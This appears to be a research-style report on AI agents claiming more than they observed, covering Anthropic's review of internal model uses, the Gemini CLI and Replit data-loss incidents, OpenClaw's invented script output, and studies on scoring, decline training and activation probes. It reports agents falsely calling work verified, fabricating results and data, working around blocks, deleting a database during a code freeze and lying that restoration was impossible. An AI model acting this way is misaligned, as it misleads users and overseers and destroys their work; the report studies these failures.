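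A direct test would give an agent some complete files and some with pages or rows missing and no notice of the loss, then ask for the probability that it had received everything. The tester could calculate AUROC for these probabilities alone. If the agent said 95% for both the full bridge report and the copy without pages 101 to 200, its confidence would not help distinguish the complete file from the incomplete one, even if its confidence in its final answers was well calibrated.

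In Vohra's test, Claude filled in the form as though an image were present even when its explanation acknowledged that there was none. This is a small sign that a model's reports on its own work can be wrong. It is safer for a user to ask something that can be checked, such as how many rows the agent processed and what the last one contains, and compare the reply with the file.

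## Failures reported in the use of coding assistants and office tools

People doing ordinary work run into the same failures that the tests in the previous sections were designed to provoke. They often notice only because something else goes wrong, such as a program that stops with an error right after the assistant called it finished. Their reports are less controlled than experiments, but they cover the full software around the model, and the better ones trace an error from the tool's first response until somebody caught it.

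### Anthropic's review of 886 uses

The most systematic source is a review in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covers 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 inside the company. Anthropic had to judge whether the model could replace its researchers and engineers, and wanted examples of it falling short of a competent person.

Claude screened the transcripts with two prompts, one for clear problems that seemed fixable and one for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would surprise colleagues. Anthropic then grouped the problems into clusters and published one example from each of five clusters, chosen partly for severity and partly for how representative and understandable they were.

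| Cluster | Count out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reports work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Works around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignores an instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invents key details that it never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

The first, second and last clusters concern claims that go beyond what the model had observed. Together they contain 60 cases, or 6.8% of the uses if no case is counted twice.

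The true figure could well be higher, because the screening depended on signs of trouble in the transcript. In the published examples from these three clusters, the sign was a failed run, a production incident or an objection from the user. If Mythos 5 stated a guess and the user accepted it, Claude would have had much less evidence of a problem. But some of the problems Claude flagged may have been false alarms. Anthropic does not explain how it selected the 886 uses, so they may not represent even its own staff's work. They also cover only one model, so they can't show whether such errors are becoming rarer.

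### A search for one kind of error

In the example from the largest cluster, an engineer switched on a change to a live system and asked Mythos 5 to monitor it. After about six minutes, the model reported that everything looked healthy, with no movement in errors. An hour later, it still found no reason to switch the change off.

The engineer had asked a broader question, but Mythos 5 searched the logs for only one error name. It correctly found nothing under that name, but about 77,000 errors had accumulated under others. The data analysis benchmarks showed the same weakness, with scripts that found only the date formats their authors had anticipated.

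After the fault was noticed, the model estimated that it had affected between 37,000 and 54,000 requests, but the correct number was around a million. Requests that hung until the user gave up, or until an hour had passed, never produced the kind of log entry the model was counting. Its data therefore left out the worst-affected requests, and the model could not have detected the gap from the remaining entries.

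Mythos 5 also attributed an unrelated alert to the change. It had taken this claim from a subagent, another copy of the model working on part of the task. When the engineer questioned the claim, the model compared the timestamps and found that the alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change took effect. Anthropic labels the case "skipped cheap verification" because comparing the two timestamps would have taken almost no effort.

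### Tests that never took place

Two other examples involve false reports about the work. In one, a user asked Mythos 5 to rebuild a revenue report after some changes. The model checked the program's structure and permissions but did not run it. It then told the user that the work was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the program immediately and got an error.

The checks were real and the model had passed them, so this was an exaggeration, which is harder to catch than a pure invention. A user who asked for evidence would have received a list of successful checks and would have had to notice that it didn't include running the report.

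In the other example, the model's claim had no such basis. Mythos 5 was helping to look for bugs in a new store for access credentials. It suspected that two credentials with the same name could be confused, which might let one customer's requests use another customer's credentials. It opened a test session to find out but did nothing in it. Its write-up nonetheless presented the confusion as a finding and called the choice of credential "indeterminate". When the user asked for proof, the model checked the session and found no events. It acknowledged that "indeterminate" implied an observation, when "we never looked".

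Anthropic also describes four sessions that it chose as typical of its staff's experience, from those an automated grader had scored near the median for value. It considers them largely successful, but two contain similar mistakes. In one, the model translated a set of test prompts into six languages and described its code as "verified by tonight's run", although the code had changed since that run. The user had to push it to run the final version. In the other, it confidently told an engineer that a software package lacked certain built-in search programs that it did include.

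Four hand-picked sessions can't establish a rate, but they suggest that the 6.8% leaves out some less serious cases. They also show that an unfounded claim often does little damage if the user knows the subject. These users were all Anthropic employees, and someone analyzing unfamiliar data would be less likely to notice a false claim.

### What a single incident can establish

Most of the evidence available outside the AI companies consists of individual incidents. One well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen in a real product and may show the steps that led to it, but it can't establish how often the failure happens. If a failure occurred in one session out of 10,000 and people ran ten million sessions a month, 1,000 sessions would go wrong every month. Three public complaints would be consistent with that rate or with one a hundred times lower.

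Users are also probably more likely to complain publicly about an obvious failure, such as losing a folder of files, than about a wrong average, which they may never notice. Incidents from different years can't show whether newer models fail less often, because the number of users and the permissions they give agents have changed.

### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Gupta described what happened in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, written under the name anuraag2601, and the AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1178*.

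Gupta asked Gemini to rename a folder and move its contents into a new folder inside it. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Gemini correctly replied that it could not rename a folder it was working in, and suggested creating the new folder first. Its command to create the folder failed, but it then moved the files one by one as if the folder existed.

Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* quotes Ars Technica's explanation of how moving files to a missing folder destroyed them. If the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows treats its name as a new name for the file. If three files are moved this way in turn, each overwrites the one before it, and only the third remains.

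| Command | What the agent expected | What Windows did |
|---|---|---|
| Move plan.txt to "project" | Folder contains plan.txt | Renamed plan.txt to "project" |
| Move notes.txt to "project" | Folder contains two files | Replaced "project" with notes.txt |
| Move budget.txt to "project" | Folder contains three files | Replaced "project" again, with budget.txt |

At the end, one file called "project" remains, with the contents of budget.txt. Each of the three moves can complete without an error, so a model that checked only for error messages would get no further warning after the first command. Listing the contents of the new folder before or after the first move would have exposed the mistake when at most one file had changed.

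Gupta found out by looking for the new folder on the desktop and not finding it, according to a second Slashdot item. After several failed searches, Gemini wrote that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically" and that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently".

That last phrase matters for deciding what was at fault. If the command returned an error and the model ignored it, the model was at fault, but if the harness passed on no error, the model could have detected the failure only by checking, and the harness was partly at fault. Gemini's explanation can't settle this, because the model wrote it afterwards and hedged it with "likely". It also wrote that the files had gone to an unknown location, but according to Ars Technica, all but the last had been overwritten.

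A Slashdot reader pointed out that adding a backslash to the end of the folder's name in the command makes Windows return an error if the folder is missing. An agent that always wrote its commands this way would have stopped at the first file, even if its model still assumed the folder existed.

Almost all the evidence for the case comes from Gupta. Gupta's post on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, linked to a full transcript, which is more than most such reports offer. But the post has since been deleted, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*.

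### Statistics from a script that never ran

The 2026 report *Agent fabricates successful execution output after tool failure*, by enchantress1016, is closer to data analysis. It concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running inside Nvidia's NemoClaw, which keeps the agent in a sandbox closed off from the rest of the computer. The report gives the steps to reproduce the failure on a preview version from March.

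A user asked OpenClaw to write a Python script that reads a CSV file (a plain-text table) and prints basic statistics. The command tool returned the error "python: command not found", but the agent reported success. It gave a row count and statistics for each column, and said the script was saved in the workspace and ready to use. When the user listed the files in the sandbox, neither the script nor a sample table was there.

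The request hadn't included a table, so the agent made up the figures it gave the user rather than misreading real data. It could have provided a script and said honestly that it had been unable to save or test it. Guo and colleagues got similar behavior by deliberately breaking tools, and this report suggests that an ordinary installation fault can have the same effect.

The sandbox contained Python, but only under the name "python3". Schackenberg (2026), in *fix(sandbox): add python -> python3 symlink in base image*, proposed a one-line repair that makes "python" work too. Nvidia's developers added an equivalent line on May 20, along with an automatic test that will fail if someone removes the line.

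This repair prevents the error that led to the invention, but the agent might invent something again if another program were missing. Schackenberg described the agent's behavior as a problem in OpenClaw, outside NemoClaw's scope, and the developers who added the repair recommended reporting it to OpenClaw.

People who looked at the failure disagree about its cause. The original reporter wrote that OpenClaw "silently discards the error" and suspected its agent loop, the part of the harness that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, Wu Long describes a failure with the same request and error message, but says that the harness "correctly passed the error back" and that the model ignored it. The post doesn't include the model's input, which would settle the question. The error message in the original report proves that the harness recorded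 the failure, but not that it showed the error to the model.

Even an error that reaches the model can arrive with a misleading label. OpenClaw's command tool used to mark a command as "completed" when the computer could not find the program, and left the error in the accompanying text. Scheduled jobs that failed this way counted as successful day after day until the developers changed the label to "failed". A model that received "completed" next to "command not found" would have had contradictory information, although a careful one should still have mentioned the error.

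Wu Long recommends that the harness check whether a file exists before letting the agent continue. This check would have caught the missing script whichever explanation is right. To catch invented statistics about a file that did exist, the harness would instead need to compare the numbers in the reply with the script's output.

### Empty queries and a deleted database

The best-known incident of this period also took place in July 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, and held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to Slashdot. Replit's chief executive responded publicly.

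The deletion was mainly a breach of instructions, and an agent that had read everything correctly could have done the same. Other parts of Lemkin's account are more relevant. Lemkin wrote that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and had lied about its test results. It had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. A developer looking at the application would have seen records and passing tests where there should have been error messages.

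When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked "in response to empty queries". A query can return nothing because the table is empty, but also because it was run on the wrong table or used a condition that no record meets, just as "No files found" in Claude Code could result from a faulty search. The agent may have taken an empty result as proof that the data were gone or broken and tried to repair them. But the only evidence for this is the agent's explanation, and a model can give a plausible explanation of its actions that is false.

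The agent's next statement shows how unreliable such accounts are. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. ITPro credits that function with averting a complete disaster. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the records might have stayed lost.

### Errors at the edge of a survey

Journalists sometimes treat any failure of AI-assisted work as a hallucination. In February 2026 the astrophysicist Paul Sutter presented a new version of a program that finds voids, the vast empty regions between galaxies. An AI model had helped write the code. In *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, Tangermann (2026) reports that about ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator said something seemed off. The program handled the edges of the galaxy surveys incorrectly, so everything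 that depended on this step was wrong too.

Edges matter in such work because a region without recorded galaxies may be a true void or a place the telescope did not cover. A program that confuses the two treats missing data as a measurement. Sutter does not say whether this was the mistake, and does not suggest that the AI model failed to read a file or invented a result. According to the article's summary, Sutter had presented "AI hallucinations", which goes further than Sutter's own description of a subtle error in an algorithm.

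The case is therefore weak evidence about how models read data, but better evidence about how people catch errors. Sutter understood the subject, had developed the earlier version and had found the AI's help indispensable, but still missed the error. A colleague caught it from a presentation, probably because they knew what to expect and the results looked wrong. Anthropic's engineers caught several errors in the same way, by noticing that a claim didn't fit something else they knew.

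### An attachment that arrived empty

OpenClaw, an agent that can receive messages from the workplace chat program Microsoft Teams, had a bug that made it miss files attached there. It had valid permission to fetch the attachment, and Microsoft's server returned a success code, but the download function produced an empty list. The agent then continued without processing the attachment.

The upload would have looked normal to the sender, since the file was visible in the conversation, but the model would have received only a message that referred to an attachment. Anthropic's tests showed that models don't always notice such a gap, so the model might have either asked about the missing file or summarized a document it had never seen.

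Such a summary could look as plausible as the national differences Copilot invented, and the user could not easily have told whether the file was missing or misread.

In the Teams case, the download function should treat an empty list as a failure when the message contains an attachment, and the harness should report that failure to both the model and the user.

### Telling model faults from harness faults

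The most useful evidence of where the fault lies is the exact input the model received after the tool call. The table groups the possible faults and gives an example of each.

| What reached the model | Where the main fault lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No error, although the tool had failed | Harness | Empty attachment in Teams |
| An incomplete or confusing result | Both | Partly canceled tool calls in Claude Code |
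| A clear result that the model ignored or overstated | Model | Mythos 5's search for one error name |

Failures that either the harness or the model could have prevented are probably common. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent page, collects open bug reports in which the model describes output that no tool produced. In the most prominent report, Claude Code had sent several tool calls at once, and some were then canceled or their results appeared empty. The model made up the missing output and even an instruction from the user. The harness could remove the gap by putting "canceled, no result" in place of each missing output, and a better model would report the gap instead of filling it. Either change could prevent the failure, so it makes little sense to look for a single cause.

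Most of the bugs in a larger study seem, on a first reading, to come from the harness. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), Zhang, Dai and colleagues classified 3,864 bugs that users had reported in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and that developers had closed by December 12, 2025. They traced 37.3% to faulty connections with other software or to configuration and setup, and only 10% to the logic and behavior of the AI. The AI's share was 6.8% for Claude Code, 13.1% for Gemini CLI and 15.4% for Codex.

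Some of the other bugs could directly deprive a model of data. In 38 of them, condensing a long conversation removed critical information. Another 18 lost part of the conversation history, and 17 involved files that were too large for the tool. In one reported bug, Codex displayed the text of a code change instead of applying it. The symptoms the researchers list include a model claiming to have done something it had not done.

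The 10% can't be taken as the model's share of all failures, though. Zhang, Dai and colleagues generally counted a model's inaccuracies as bugs only when a tool repeatedly gave wrong output or misread instructions, and they note that users rarely report ordinary inaccuracies. They also studied only closed reports. Developers can close a report about a broken connection by repairing it, but a report that the model sometimes invents results may stay open for a long time. The reports of invented output in Claude Code were still open in June 2026. Users are also less likely to notice a fabricated row count than a crash.

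The two kinds of fault also differ in how well a developer can confirm a repair. Nvidia's developers could build the sandbox, type "python" and see the program start, and their automatic test will repeat the essential part of that check. The checks they listed confirmed that the command now works, but did not include the original request for a script, so the developers did not find out whether the agent would still invent statistics after another error. To test that, they would have had to break a tool deliberately and repeat the request many times.

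## Why models answer beyond their evidence

Repairs like Nvidia's remove one situation in which models invent results. To prevent this more generally, developers need to know why it happens. Researchers mainly blame the way tests and training score answers, or a lack of training examples in which the data are missing. Others have looked inside models for signs that an answer lacks support.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

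Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student in such an exam, who does best by never leaving a blank. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers checked gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its instructions could lead a grader to score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

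A short calculation gives the penalty needed to discourage guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstention when this is above 0, which happens when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The dollar example in the section on confidence, which has a threshold of 50%, is the case where L is 1. The last two columns below show the expected score for a blind guess among five options and for an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

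| Penalty L | Answer only if p is above | Blind guess (p = 20%) | Likely answer (p = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.00 | −1.00 |

Without a penalty, even the blind guess is worth making. With a penalty of 3, the model should give the likely answer but not the guess. (The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

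Real scores show the same effect. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini was therefore more accurate, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the models were told in the prompt that only correct answers counted and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

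### How well scoring explains the failures

If models guess because of how they are scored, they should guess less when a prompt states the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. At stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

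Overconfidence probably explains much of this. Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that models' decisions largely fit their own estimates of success, which were too high. A model that wrongly puts its chance of being right at 95% will answer even when it should abstain below 90%. Stating the penalty for a wrong answer lets the model work out when to abstain but doesn't correct its estimate.

Changing the reward during training should have a stronger effect, and there is some evidence that it does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behavior more likely, and gave partial credit for "I don't know." Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that scoring can change how often a model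 guesses, but not that scoring is why existing models guess.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn credit whenever the search finds nothing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites work by Yin that links reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems to hallucinated tool use. That training rewarded only replies with the right number, so it never rewarded a model for declining to answer. This fits Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 did worse with missing attachments because it was more willing to answer.

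The incentive to guess is much weaker for open-ended questions. A blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time, but an invented license plate is almost never right, so accuracy scoring gives a model almost no reason to invent one. Gemini 3 Pro still invented one, and it may have picked up a general habit of answering by training on questions where guessing raises the score. The threshold formula does not establish that training generalizes this way. GPT-5.1 got fewer questions right when told to guess than when it answered as though it had the image, which is hard to explain if it was deliberately guessing all along.

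Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state their penalties for wrong answers in the prompt. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* objects that this would affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data, and that models would still need separate training in honesty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists further sources of overconfidence, including training on human ratings that reward confident answers whether or not they are right. Three of the four researchers behind the scoring argument worked at OpenAI when they first published it. It puts much of the responsibility on public benchmarks, but developers decide what to reward in training.

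### Cases that training never covers

The other main explanation is that models rarely see missing data during training. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, develop it for images. Training normally shows a model an image, a question and the right answer, and adjusts the model to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how poorly it predicts that answer. Their first proposition compares the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it:

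loss without the image − loss with the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, so the difference is the information the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose every question asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the X-ray always settles it. If half the answers are yes, ignoring the X-rays adds 1 bit of loss per question. If 90% are yes, it adds 0.47 bits, and if 99% are yes, only 0.08. The more predictable the answers, the less training pushes the model to use the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues suspected something similar, that models learn to skip the image when they can answer more easily from their knowledge of language.

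How much accuracy a model would lose by ignoring images depends heavily on the subject. Ahmed and colleagues used questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. Seeing the image raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point in one domain and 77 in another.

Ahmed and colleagues' second proposition concerns images that are absent or unrelated to the question. Ordinary training includes no such cases, so it doesn't directly influence how the model responds to them. They suppose that the model averages over the images that the question makes likely and answers about those. This would explain why invented diagnoses lean toward disease, because people mostly collect and ask about scans that show something noteworthy.

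The averaging is an assumption, but some findings fit it well. In Vohra's test, Claude began to diagnose melanoma when the prompt described an older white man, as one would expect if the description changed which image was likely. Averaging does not explain why replacing "mole" with "lesion" stopped this, since the two words suggest similar pictures.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tested their explanation by adding the missing cases to training in two stages. In the first, the model gets a question and five candidate images or sets of images, only one of which belongs with the question. Training adjusts the component that passes image information to the language model so that the correct candidate matches the question best. In the second stage, *support completion*, the model gets each question four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the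 same domain and an image from another domain. It learns to answer when given the correct image and to decline in the other three cases.

The test used 1,000 new question groups, each with the same four kinds of image. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using a caption of the image the model had received. Across 15 training runs on ten open models, the two stages cut the rate of mirages on unsuitable images from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table averages four runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

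| Image and error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black image, invented answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another domain, invented answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same domain, invented answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image, refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The training almost eliminated invented answers about black images. It reduced them much less when the model was given the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, because the model then has to notice that the details don't fit the question. A hospital would also find this mistake the hardest to spot. A similar mistake with a spreadsheet would be answering from last year's accounts instead of this year's.

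The model also refused more questions about good images. Across the four runs, it refused between 3.5% and 25% of the questions with the correct image, and the runs with the fewest invented answers refused the most. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced invented answers to 2.9% but refused 44% of the valid questions. Part of the improvement therefore comes from greater caution in general, just as the stricter code reviewers also rejected correct code. Developers can adjust this caution after training. For one Qwen run, a small change to the model's tendency to decline cut wrongful refusals from 29% to 10% but raised invented answers from 6% to about 10%.

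### Which examples made the difference

Ahmed and colleagues found the strongest evidence for the explanation by varying the extra training examples. They used only the second stage and tested Qwen on a separate set of 500 question groups.

| Extra training examples | Invented answers on unsuitable images |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions to decline | 77.3% |
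| Correct and black images | 61.1% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% |

The model that learned to decline unanswerable questions about correct images still invented answers in 77% of cases where the image was the problem. It also needed training examples in which the image was the reason for refusing. Training on black images taught it to decline only black images, and it still invented answers for 92% of the wrong images.

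The style of the answers may account for some of the jump to 96.4%, so the jump doesn't prove that ordinary training causes mirages. Telling the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Training on short answers may have had the same effect by leaving the model no room to mention a problem, as OpenAI's strict output rules seem to have done.

Instructing the original model to abstain when appropriate also cut its rate to 7% without any training, although it then refused 38% of the valid questions. The model must already have been able to tell suitable images from unsuitable ones to some extent. The gap in its training therefore seems to be more about how it uses this information than whether it has it.

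The first stage contributed little. Ahmed and colleagues trained the version they had analyzed mathematically, but mirages stayed near their original level. They therefore used a different version, which their theorem does not cover, and on its own it raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45% to 73%. The second stage succeeded, but this does not directly prove what caused the mirages, because training on suitable examples can fix a fault whatever its cause.

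The reported rates are probably too high, because people who checked a sample of replies confirmed only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts. They still ranked the versions of the model in the same order as the judge did. The trained model's mirage rate also fell on MMStar, a separate benchmark, from 38% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. But the study did not train the leading commercial models, and it used black images for the missing evidence, whereas a failed upload usually delivers no image.

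### Signs of an unsupported answer inside the model

If a model's internal activity differed when its answer had no support, a monitor could detect unsupported answers even when their wording didn't reveal them. Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for such a difference in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B. They recorded the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes while processing its input, and trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from them whether an answer was suspect or sound.

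The labels came from the earlier comparison of the model's replies with and without the image. Suspect and sound answers may also differ in subject or length, which a probe could use to tell them apart. To limit this, the researchers reworded each question four times and looked for cases where one wording led to a suspect answer and another to a sound one about the same image. They also trained a simple classifier on the text of the answers alone. If the probe did no better than this classifier, the activations would add no information beyond the text.

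| Benchmark | Ovis, probe | Ovis, text only | Qwen, probe | Qwen, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75% | 62% | 72% | 59% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65% | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA | 68% | 67% | 57% | 45% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. The probe beat the text classifier in every comparison, though twice by three points or less. The activations evidently contain some information about which answers are suspect, but far too little to flag those answers reliably.

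Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 71–97%. This result is much less impressive than it looks, because the label also came from comparing the two runs. If the model writes almost the same words both times, its activations while writing them will tend to be similar too. Anyone who has run the model twice could compare the answers without a probe.

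The label is also only a proxy for whether the model used the image, because the model can give the same answer by reading the image carefully or by guessing.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model answers from the wording of the question, and sometimes it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues to the answer, so the researchers think false images cause most mirages there. But sorting the questions by whether a person would need the image did not make the probes more accurate. If the researchers are right, removing clues from a benchmark's text would prevent only some mirages.

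### Whether the model "knows" it has not seen the data

The probes in the table read activations from runs in which the model had received the image. The results are therefore evidence about whether the model used the image, and they don't show that a model can detect when an image is missing.

Even if a detector could always identify missing images from a model's activations, this would prove little about what the model knows. The activations are bound to differ when there is no image to process, just as a program's memory differs when a file has not loaded, whether or not the program checks for the file. To find out whether a model uses this difference, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the model started declining to answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

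Ahmed and colleagues used questions with unsuitable images to test a detector based on the model's internal activity. It reduced Qwen's invented answers to 5.4% but led to refusals on 38% of the valid questions. A separate program that compared the image with the question reduced invented answers to 6.0%, with refusals on 26%. A developer who wants to block mirages may therefore gain nothing by reading the model's internal activity instead of checking the input directly.

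What models write is better evidence of what information they can use. In most of its melanoma replies, Claude stated that the image was missing and named the disease anyway. We can reasonably say that the model "knew" the image was missing in those cases, if this means only that the information was available and affected what it wrote. Other mirages contain no such statement, but it would be wrong to assume that the model was hiding something.

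### Matching the explanations to the failures

The two main explanations are compatible, and each fits some failures better than others. The scoring explanation is most convincing when an agent receives an error message and leaves it out of its report, because an answer that looks complete may score higher than an admission of failure. GPT-5 often didn't mention that a file reader was broken, which suggests that gaps in training may matter too.

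Ahmed and colleagues' first proposition fits better than scoring as an explanation of why models misread plots whose trend has been reversed. A model can predict the usual trend in a famous dataset from the names on the axes, so training gives it little reason to check the picture. This matches the finding that the same models read plots with neutral labels well, but the proposition doesn't explain why a correct description in words failed to change the main model's answer. Scoring doesn't explain the misreadings because the plots showed the correct answer, so the models had no need to guess or abstain.

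When software cuts pages from a report and leaves no trace, no scoring rule or training could teach a model to tell the result from a complete but shorter report, so neither explanation is needed. Only the software that made the cut can supply the missing information.

Changing the scoring alone would probably not be enough for missing images, since the model that learned to decline only unanswerable questions kept inventing answers about unsuitable images. The effect of adding the missing cases to training may not last either. GPT-5 was trained on such cases, but GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5 on OpenAI's test with absent charts. This may be because later training rewarded answering more strongly than admitting that something was missing.
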